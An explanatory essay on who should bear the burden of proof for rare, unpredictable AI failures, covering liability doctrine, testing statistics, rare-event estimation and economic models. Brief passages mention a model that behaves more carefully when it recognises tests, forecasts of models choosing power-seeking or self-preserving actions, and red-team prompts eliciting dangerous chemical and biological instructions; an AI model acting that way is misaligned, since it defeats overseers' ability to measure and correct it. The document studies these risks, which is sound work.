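# Who should carry the burden of proof for rare, unpredictable AI failures

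## What a burden of proof decides, and why rare AI failures make it matter

A burden of proof is a rule that settles who loses a dispute when the facts remain unclear. Courts apply such rules in lawsuits, and regulators apply them, often without using the name, when they decide whether a product may go on sale. The Black's Law Dictionary definition, quoted in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, covers disputes with no evidence and those where "the answer is simply too difficult to find".

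Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) can easily fall into that last group. A system that has worked well millions of times may produce one dangerous answer that nobody foresaw and nobody can reproduce. The injured person cannot show what the developer (the organisation that built and trained the system) did wrong, and the developer could not have shown beforehand that the system was safe. Whichever side bears the burden of proof will therefore often lose.

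### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. One is the *burden of production*, the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court or regulator to consider it. A user who sues over a chatbot's medical advice but has no record of the conversation may not meet this burden. According to *Burden Of Production* in Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996), a party must meet it to avoid a dismissal or a directed verdict, in which the judge decides the point instead of the jury.

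The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence leaves the matter undecided. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) concerned two benefits claims, one of them from the widow of Michael Santoro. He had hurt his back and neck at work, learned within months that he had nerve cancer, and died. She claimed that the work injury had disabled and killed him. A judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong and awarded her benefits, because the Department of Labor resolved ties in favour of claimants. The Supreme Court held that a federal statute puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award, so hers could not stand, even though the evidence was the same.

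The *standard of proof*, which is separate from the burden, is how convincing the evidence must be. In American civil cases the default is "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to prove that its sales representatives fell outside the overtime laws. The lower courts had required "clear and convincing" evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the default applied, which divides the risk of error about equally between the two sides. The distributor carried the burden even though it was the defendant, so the burden need not fall on the party that sues. The workers had also argued that employers should meet a higher standard because they control much of the evidence. The court rejected this because employers also control much of the evidence in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard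 applies. An AI developer that alone holds the records can expect to face the ordinary standard too, unless a legislature provides otherwise.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a fact that the court takes as true unless the other side rebuts it. In *Greenwich Collieries*, for example, the judge presumed that mining had caused a miner's black lung disease if the miner had worked in the mines for at least ten years. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the default in US federal courts, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The defendant must produce some evidence against the presumed fact, but the claimant must still persuade the court. A statute can shift the burden of persuasion as well, so that the defendant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A law that "presumes" an AI developer's fault could shift the burden of production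 alone or both burdens, and the difference is large for failures that nobody can explain.

### What an injured person has to prove

Almost any claim for compensation requires proof of harm and of causation. The legal regimes differ in what they add.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, a failure called breach. *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), from the British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law-reform body, sets out the elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, the claimant suffered damage, and the breach caused that damage. For causation, Canadian courts ask whether the damage would probably not have happened but for the breach. Foreseeability limits the whole inquiry. A defendant is liable only for a "real risk", somewhere between a bare possibility and a probability, that a reasonable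 person in its position would not have dismissed as far-fetched.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care, so the claimant must prove harm and causation but not breach. Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The claimant must show a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings and link it to the harm. Under the European test, as described in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. American courts tend to ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For a trained model, the claimant would have to show that some other way of building or training it would have prevented one particular output. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint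 Research Centre, consider that unfeasible for some victims.

The law is partly unsettled on which liability regime governs AI. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article, that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. No state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. An American claimant therefore has to plan on proving breach, the element most affected by the problems that follow.

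### Ten failures a day

Suppose an AI assistant gives seriously harmful advice once in 10 million sessions and serves 100 million sessions a day. That is an average of ten failures a day, or about 3,650 a year, though fewer people will be harmed because some will ignore the advice or check it. If the failures occur independently, the chance of a day without one is roughly 1 in 22,000. Yet someone who opens one session every day for a year has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of encountering a failure.

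Both descriptions are correct, but they support different legal conclusions. The danger to any one user is so slight that a developer might reasonably spend nothing more on it. Across all users, though, the same failure produces dangerous advice every day. Whether the developer faced a "real risk" depends heavily on which figure the court sees, and only the developer is likely to know the daily total, though even it may not if it never checked.

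### Rare failures and unpredictable failures

A *rare failure* is a harmful behaviour that occurs in so few uses that ordinary testing will probably miss it. An *unpredictable failure* is one whose form or trigger nobody had identified before it occurred. A failure can be rare without being unpredictable, or unpredictable without being rare, though people tend to treat the two as the same.

If the assistant's developer had seen one wrong drug dose in a very long series of tests and released the system anyway, later wrong doses would be rare but foreseen. By contrast, Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed often and unexpectedly. Tay was built to learn conversation from Twitter users, and within hours of its launch in 2016 it was posting many racist and pro-Nazi messages. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The company had some reason to be surprised. According to the British Columbia Law Institute,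 a similar Microsoft chatbot in China had gathered 40 million users without behaving offensively.

A fatal collision in 2018 combined the two. The British Columbia Law Institute recounts that an autonomous test vehicle struck a woman walking a bicycle, on a route that the developer's vehicles had completed safely 50,000 times. The driving software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown stationary object, and settled on a moving bicycle only about a second before impact. The human test driver was looking at a phone. Somebody crossing the road on foot is about as foreseeable as a traffic hazard can be, but the software's repeated reclassification of her was harder to foresee.

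Whether an AI failure was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it, and much of the legal argument about AI is over how specific that description should be. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users cannot anticipate how an AI system will misbehave, because they expect something that talks like a person to err like one. Developers could learn a good deal by testing but have little incentive to test. They do know that their systems will behave in unexpected ways, and Rane would judge each party by what it knew or could have learned about the system. If it is enough to foresee that something will go wrong, foreseeability no longer limits liability, and negligence moves towards strict liability. But if the developer must have foreseen the exact trigger, nearly every new kind of failure goes uncompensated, and developers can reduce their liability by testing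 less.

Rarity and unpredictability also make it hard to prove safety before release in different ways. A developer can in principle address rarity by running more tests, though the number needed becomes very large. But if nobody has identified what triggers a failure, more of the same tests may find nothing, because they don't include the situation that sets it off.

### Opacity, replays and records

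Three features of AI systems make both problems worse. The first is opacity. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that even the people who built a system, with full access to its code, training data and trained parameters, may be unable to work out how these combine into a decision. An engineer who understands why a bolt shears doesn't need to break a million bolts, but opacity rules out using that kind of understanding in place of long testing for rare AI failures. For unpredictable failures, it means nobody can reason from the design to the behaviour. Stopping a system from learning after release doesn't help either. "Frozen" systems are still erratic where their training data was thin or the model fitted that data too closely, so a tiny change in input can abruptly change the output.

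Rare failures are also hard to reproduce. The same input can yield different outputs, which Rane traces partly to the hardware and partly to settings that control how varied a model's answers are. Suppose the exact conversation that harmed a user leads to the harmful answer once in a hundred replays. An expert who replays it fifty times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Developers also update and retire models, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, so the version that gave the harmful answer may no longer be available to examine.

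The developer also controls the records. The ten people who receive dangerous advice on the same day each have one conversation and do not know of one another, so only the developer's logs could reveal a pattern. Only its internal test reports could show whether it foresaw the failure. Cen and colleagues list seven things that the developer has and claimants mostly lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. They describe a Catch-22 in which a claimant cannot justify a request for access without the information requested, and the company need not grant access without a justification.

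Their clearest numbers come from criminal cases. Defendants have sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, in 24 contested proceedings, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Because these defendants were challenging evidence against them, the figure measures how courts treat requests to inspect proprietary software and is little direct evidence about injury claims. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey court granted access in 2021 after hearing about a similar program. An audit of that program's source code had found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt. The choice was not apparent from the program's documentation, and the code was available only because an earlier court had ordered its release.

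The deployer, the organisation that uses a system, may know as little about how it works as the person harmed. The British Columbia Law Institute reports that when teachers in Houston challenged dismissals based on a proprietary scoring system, the supplier withheld the algorithms and code from both the teachers and the school district. Pre-trial questioning is also limited in British Columbia, where a developer's witness must answer questions of fact but need not give an opinion on why a given input led to a harmful output.

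Ramakrishnan is less pessimistic about claimants' chances. He thinks that when a chatbot has encouraged a child to commit suicide, the behaviour is so egregious that the family will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. The burden still adds cost and uncertainty, which lowers settlements and deters some people from suing. His view seems right for outrageous behaviour, but it is much less reassuring for a wrong dosage in a fluent and polite answer, which may look like a mistake that any careful developer's system could make.

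### Six ways to assign the burden

Legislators and courts have several options, and they can combine them.

| Allocation | Who must prove what | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claimant proves everything | The injured person proves harm, causation, and breach or defect | The injured person loses |
| 2. Claimant proves a malfunction | The injured person proves harm, causation and a clear malfunction; the court may then infer fault | The injured person loses, unless the court draws the inference |
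| 3. Presumed fault or defect | The developer must disprove fault or defect | The developer loses on that point |
| 4. Strict liability | The injured person proves harm and causation; the developer's care is irrelevant | The injured person loses if causation is unclear |
| 5. Regulator proves danger | A regulator must show danger before it can restrict the system | The system stays in use |
| 6. Developer proves safety | The developer must show that the system is safe before release | The system stays off the market |

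Allocation 2 is related to *res ipsa loquitur*, an old rule that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that occurred. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a version of this rule for AI models within negligence law, and describes allocation 3, which puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, as the more aggressive form of the same idea. Allocation 6 may call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

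Under allocation 1, one of the assistant's ten daily victims needs evidence about how the developer trained and tested the model. Under allocation 2, a transcript in which the assistant recommends a lethal dose might be enough evidence of breach. Under allocation 3, the developer must produce its test results and monitoring records or lose on breach. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove that the developer was careless, but she must still show that the advice, and not her illness, caused the harm. Under allocation 5, an agency has to detect ten bad sessions among 100 million, probably from logs it does not hold. Under allocation 6, the developer has to find such failures before anyone uses the product.

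Each of the six allocations can be judged by whether it rewards a developer for making its system predictable and auditable, and by what drawbacks it has. A system is auditable if it leaves records from which an outsider can establish what it did and what its developer knew. But Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under allocation 1, for example, a report of a dangerous test result is the claimant's best evidence, and a missing log helps the defence. Allocation 3 reverses this incentive, because a developer with no records has no evidence to rebut the presumption. Under strict liability, the test report does less damage because the claimant does not have to prove fault, but a developer might still prefer to have no logs if causation is in doubt.

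Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would suppress benefits that AI brings to people who never pay the developer for them. David Vladeck, an American scholar and early advocate of strict liability for AI, argues that it spares everyone the expense of litigating over a fault that nobody can establish. Requiring proof of safety before release means that people who would benefit from a safe system go without it while its developer gathers the evidence.

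## How much testing can prove about a rare failure

A developer that has to show its system is safe before release will usually begin by testing it. A modest test will reveal frequent failures, but if failures are rare, the developer may see none and then has to work out how much a clean record proves.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of completing n sessions without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run of that length becomes implausible. By convention, implausible means a chance of 5 percent, which gives

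(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate were any higher than the bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of lying below the bound.

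The AI assistant in the earlier example gives seriously harmful advice once in 10 million sessions. Tests of different sizes would fare as follows.

| Sessions tested, no failures seen | Failure rate the test can rule out (95% confidence) | Chance that the test misses the assistant's failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | above 1 in 3,300 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | above 1 in 330,000 | 90% |
| 10 million | above 1 in 3.3 million | 37% |
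| 30 million | above 1 in 10 million | 5% |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, so the top row is closest to ordinary practice.

Relaxing the standard of proof to 50 percent confidence still leaves the developer needing about 7 million sessions without a failure, while 99 percent confidence requires 46 million. A good system can also fail the test by bad luck. The assistant would have to be nearly 60 times safer than the limit its developer is trying to prove to have a 95 percent chance of getting through 30 million sessions without a failure. If one failure turns up, the developer needs about 47 million sessions in total to support the same claim.

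A person or program also has to check the answers. If the checker misses half of the dangerous ones, the test needs twice as many sessions. Wrongly flagging even one safe answer in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms in 30 million sessions.

### Three billion flights

Aerospace engineers reached this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered programs whose failure could kill people. The targets were failure probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets the strictest target would take 3 billion missions without a failure. If each mission lasted an hour, one computer would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand computers in parallel would still need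 more than 300.

Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they also require too much testing. Software fault tolerance relies on separate teams writing several versions of the same program. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 missions, all three will fail together only once in a billion. But nobody can confirm that the failures are independent at such low rates without the testing that the method was supposed to avoid.

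An AI developer that adds a second model as a safety filter relies on the same multiplication. If the assistant writes dangerous advice once in 10,000 sessions and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in 10 million. But if the two models learned from similar data, the filter may miss the same answers the assistant gets wrong, and the true rate could be far higher.

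The reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they wrote the paper in response to a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. A system might well meet that requirement, but a regulator could not confirm it through testing.

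### Miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's test cars had by then covered about 1.3 million miles. Even at 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts when it tests components, the company would need about 64 million miles without a death.

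Those figures assume a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

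Showing that the cars are *better* than people is even harder. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure as 5 billion miles for a 20 percent improvement, and criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is sound, because RAND's formula gives about 78 million miles for cars that are 80 percent safer than human drivers, which cannot be right when even cars that never kill anyone need 275 million.

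### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
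|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | not given | not given | too few miles to tell |

The third row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. Waymo reached firm conclusions with far fewer miles than the billions RAND calculated because it looked at outcomes more common than death and the differences turned out to be large.

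At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, so even a record of no deaths would not quite be enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. If Waymo had one death, human drivers would do at least as well by luck about one time in five. This is only a rough guide, because city streets differ from the national average. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge fatal crashes separately. It points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. The evidence is also inconclusive for some types of crash. Among crashes that set off an airbag, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions against an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant difference.

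Waymo chose its own methods, but others have found similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The abstract of the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, limits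 the finding to the driverless vehicles studied.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Cruise, a rival, had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data, but nobody can tell from the federal reports whether that is a lot for the distance its cars drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports because it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. That method can't show how often the cars crash. Similarly, if an AI developer disclosed every harmful answer but not the number of sessions, nobody could tell from those disclosures how often its system gives harmful answers.

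Nearly all of this evidence comes from carrying passengers on public roads. If a regulator had required it before release, Waymo could not have collected it. To decide whether to release new software, Waymo relies on a safety case, which draws on more than crash counts.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The rule of three holds only if the tests resemble real use, the tests are independent of one another, and the system stays the same throughout. Waymo's figures don't fully meet these conditions, because they leave out freeways, come from cities with little snow, and combine many software releases. Tests of a general-purpose AI assistant are much further from meeting them.

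Real use is the hardest thing to imitate in testing. Suppose the assistant goes wrong only when a user mentions a particular pair of medicines. One session in 10,000 mentions the pair, and one in 1,000 of those ends in dangerous advice, so the overall rate is one in 10 million. If the testers are healthy young people who never mention these medicines, 30 million clean sessions prove nothing about the danger. But a developer that knows about the pair can test that situation alone, and 3,000 clean sessions, a ten-thousandth as many, will show that the failure rate there is below one in 1,000. Testing for a rare failure can therefore take fairly few sessions if someone has foreseen it, and it takes enormous numbers mainly when nobody has identified the trigger.

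The way people use a model also changes after release. Jones and colleagues point out that people use models for new purposes as the models become more capable, and that those who want harmful answers adapt their requests when the model refuses. Even a large number of past sessions is therefore a poor sample of future ones.

Tests that resemble one another are not independent. A developer might produce 30 million test sessions by writing 300,000 scenarios and having a program rephrase each one a hundred times. If the assistant handles all hundred versions of a scenario in the same way, the developer has in effect run 300,000 tests, and can rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000.

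Strictly speaking, a test record covers only the version tested, and the count of sessions starts again from zero after each update, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. The assistant's users supply 30 million sessions in about seven hours, so its developer could in principle repeat the count every time. But the public would then be the test subjects, and at a failure rate of one in 10 million sessions, three of them on average would receive dangerous advice before the count was complete.

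Testing would prove even less if the model could distinguish tests from real conversations and was more careful in tests. Running more sessions would reduce random error, but the results would still underestimate how often the model fails in real use. The developer would have to make its tests indistinguishable from real use, or wait until after release and examine real conversations.

### Starting from what engineers already know

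Bayesian inference, unlike the rule of three, takes into account what people knew about the system before testing. The assessor begins with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is, and adjusts it as results come in.

A prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely is of little help. After 30 million sessions without a failure, it still implies only a 23 percent chance that the next 100 million, a single day's use, will be free of failures too. A hopeful prior has the opposite fault, because a developer can build most of its own conclusion into the prior.

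Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use prior knowledge without that bias. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100 million. Many priors fit that belief, and the assessor must use the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. In this example, that prior places 90 percent of the probability on a rate of exactly one in 100 million and the other 10 percent just above one in 10 million, the limit the developer wants to meet. About 8 million clean sessions then raise confidence that the system meets the limit from 90 to 95 percent, compared with 30 million under the rule of three. But if the initial confidence is only 50 percent, the developer needs about 33 million sessions, which is more than the rule of three requires.

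The reduction in testing thus comes from the prior, which somebody has to justify. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied a version of the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They expected substantial advantages if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. A trained model offers few such reasons if its builders cannot trace its behaviour to its design. In a dispute, the party with the burden of persuasion would have to defend its prior as well as its test results.

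Zhao and colleagues also fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. They thought these models could help in planning tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends the conservative method, warns against using the trend in disengagements to support a safety claim and shows that naive attempts at caution can make an assessment too optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) continue research on the method, and both draw on earlier work that doesn't assume tests are independent. Better mathematics can deal with correlated tests, but we would still not know how a trained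 model works.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Other researchers have tried to extract more information from the model itself. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) formally define the problem as estimating how likely a model is to produce a precisely defined behaviour on an input drawn at random from a given range. Ordinary sampling fails when this probability is far below one divided by the number of samples, because the tester sees no failures and cannot distinguish a chance of one in 10 billion from a chance ten billion times smaller.

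Researchers have compared two alternatives to ordinary sampling for estimating how often a model produces a rare behaviour. In importance sampling, the tester searches for inputs that make the behaviour more likely, tests those heavily, and then corrects the estimate for having chosen them. In activation extrapolation, the tester uses the numerical scores that the model computes before it picks an output to estimate how often they would favour the rare one. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, the behaviour tested was the choice of one particular token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Recommending a lethal dose has no such simple definition, because an assistant can phrase the same bad advice in thousands of ways.

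A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), also estimates only the probability of a single token, in the range between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A tester first estimates how often the model comes slightly close to producing the token, then how often those cases come closer still, and so on. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, which is common enough to measure. The paper also introduces a new way to score such estimates, since an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate can waste an auditor's time.

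### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied broader behaviours. They used the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that it usually refuses might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. In an ordinary test, a hundred refused prompts look identical, but their elicitation probabilities show which came closest to producing a harmful answer.

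The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as the highest flood in a century. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores tend towards one of three distributions. The researchers assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the score of the worst prompt among n rises in a roughly straight line with log n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the much larger number of prompts expected after release.

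The main experiment used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to get instructions from 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The method used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. A simpler statistical model, fitted to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

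The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would routinely produce harmful output. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler model's were off by a factor of thousands. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their predictions of when the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of attempts were correct 75 percent of the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, with fairly small errors, but they tested this with artificial multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what the model does in open-ended conversation.

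Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they never forecast across more than a thousandfold increase in prompts, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much. They also acknowledge that their forecasts depend on ten data points and assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. They suggest running the method continuously after release, when a developer can use real prompts to refine its forecasts and detect an approaching danger before the first harmful answer.

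A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of 50 won't satisfy a regulator who wants 95 percent confidence that a system is safe. It could be more useful in a negligence claim. If a few hundred prompts can show that a harmful answer is likely among the next 90,000, a developer will find it harder to argue that the failure was too rare to foresee. This applies only to harms the developer thought to look for, because a tester has to name a behaviour before estimating its probability. The method can still uncover an unexpected trigger for a known kind of harm.

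### Who loses when the proof must be statistical

One transcript in which the assistant recommends a lethal dose disproves the claim that it never does so, which no number of clean sessions could have proved. But one failure in a million sessions doesn't refute a claimed failure rate of one in 10 million, because an assistant with exactly that rate would fail at least once in a million sessions about 10 percent of the time. The developer would, however, need many more clean sessions to support the claim.

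The difficulty affects whichever side has to supply the proof. Suppose the law sets a limit of one failure in 10 million sessions, and the party with the burden must prove its case with 95 percent confidence from 30 million sessions. A developer whose system is twice as safe as the limit must show no failures at all, and has only a 22 percent chance of doing so. If a regulator instead has to prove that a system is too dangerous, and its true failure rate is twice the limit, the regulator needs at least seven failures to rule out bad luck and has only a 39 percent chance of seeing that many. In both cases the party with the burden is right about the system but will probably lose, so requiring statistical proof largely decides the outcome in advance.

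With more data, the developer could easily tell whether the assistant is twice as safe as the limit or twice as dangerous, provided that it had kept the records and checked them. The assistant handles about 3 billion sessions in a month, which should contain about 150 failures in the first case and 600 in the second.

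## Economic models of how the burden changes a developer's choices

A developer can foresee that lawsuits over rare failures will often be decided by missing evidence, and this may affect how careful it chooses to be. Economists model this with a developer that minimizes its costs, including the damages it expects to pay. Real companies also care about their reputations and users, but the simple model makes it easy to see how careful a developer would be under each burden-of-proof rule.

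### When a precaution is worth taking

In the standard model, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $50,000 precaution would lower that chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $100,000 to $20,000. Since it would prevent $80,000 of expected harm for $50,000, a developer that skips it is careless.

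The harm from a rare AI failure falls on other people, so the developer compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it expects to pay. Those damages depend on who has to prove what.

| Rule | Expected cost of being careless | Expected cost of being careful | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove carelessness, and succeeds 30% of the time | $30,000 | $50,000 | Skip the precaution |
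| Fault presumed; careless developers rebut it 10% of the time, careful ones 80% | $90,000 | $54,000 | Take the precaution |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $70,000 | Take the precaution |

In the first row, the careless developer expects to pay 30 percent of $100,000, which is less than the precaution costs. In the second row, it expects to pay 90 percent of that amount, while the careful developer pays for the precaution and expects to pay 20 percent of the remaining $20,000. Under strict liability, both pay for all the harm they cause.

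The result depends on the percentages, which are illustrative. If claimants could prove carelessness more than half the time, the traditional rule would be enough to make the developer take the precaution. The presumption works only if courts can tell careful developers from careless ones. If both kinds rebutted it half the time, being careful would cost the developer $60,000 and being careless $50,000, so it would again skip the precaution.

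The most a developer would spend on the precaution also depends on the rule, rising from $30,000 under the first rule to $80,000 under strict liability and $86,000 under the presumption. Only the strict liability figure equals the $80,000 of harm the precaution prevents. The presumption can make developers slightly too cautious, because taking the precaution also improves their chances in court.

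All these figures are based on the assumptions that every victim sues and can prove causation, that courts never find a careful developer careless when the claimant has the burden, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that the developer can pay. Relaxing these assumptions changes some of the results.

### Who should produce the evidence

Lawsuits do cost money, and Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, asked which assignment of the burden of production keeps that cost down. In their basic model, both sides know what the evidence shows, the evidence is conclusive, and presenting it costs less than losing the case. The party with the burden then presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other party stays silent. If the claimant has the burden, somebody spends money on evidence only when the developer was careless. If the developer has it, somebody spends money only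 when the developer was careful. A court that wants to minimise the cost should therefore put the burden on the claimant if

(probability of carelessness) × (claimant's cost of proof) < (probability of care) × (developer's cost of proof)

Both probabilities take into account what the court already knows about the accident. Hay and Spier give an example in which 90 percent of people take due care and claimants' evidence costs 50 percent more than defendants'. In that case, the burden should stay with the claimant unless the accident is more than six times as likely if someone is careless as if they take due care.

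In the AI example, the accident is five times as likely if the developer was careless. If 90 percent of developers are careful, the burden should move to the developer once the claimant's evidence costs more than 1.8 times as much as the developer's. The ratio could easily be higher for claimants who lack the model, the logs and the expertise. Discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, doesn't remove this difference in cost because, as Hay and Spier point out, a claimant who doesn't know which files matter may pay to search through many that contain nothing useful.

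The idea of placing the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence most cheaply has several names. Parisi and Frezza, in *Burdens of Proof in Establishing Negligence*, discuss it as the "cheapest evidence-producer" criterion. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Presumption of Negligence*, propose looking for the "best discovery-bearer". They consider how a presumption affects investment in evidence technology, how careful people are and how much risky activity they undertake. A rule that only minimised the cost of existing evidence would not account for a developer's ability to decide in advance how much evidence there will be.

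Hay and Spier also found that, under their assumptions, the burden of proof does not affect whether the defendant takes care. A careless developer would face $100,000 in expected damages whoever had the burden, because the evidence would always reveal its carelessness. A careful developer with the burden would pay for the precaution and occasionally for its defence. If a defence cost $1 million, it would add only $2,000 to the developer's expected costs, so taking care would still be much cheaper. They made no claim about how often this happens in real life.

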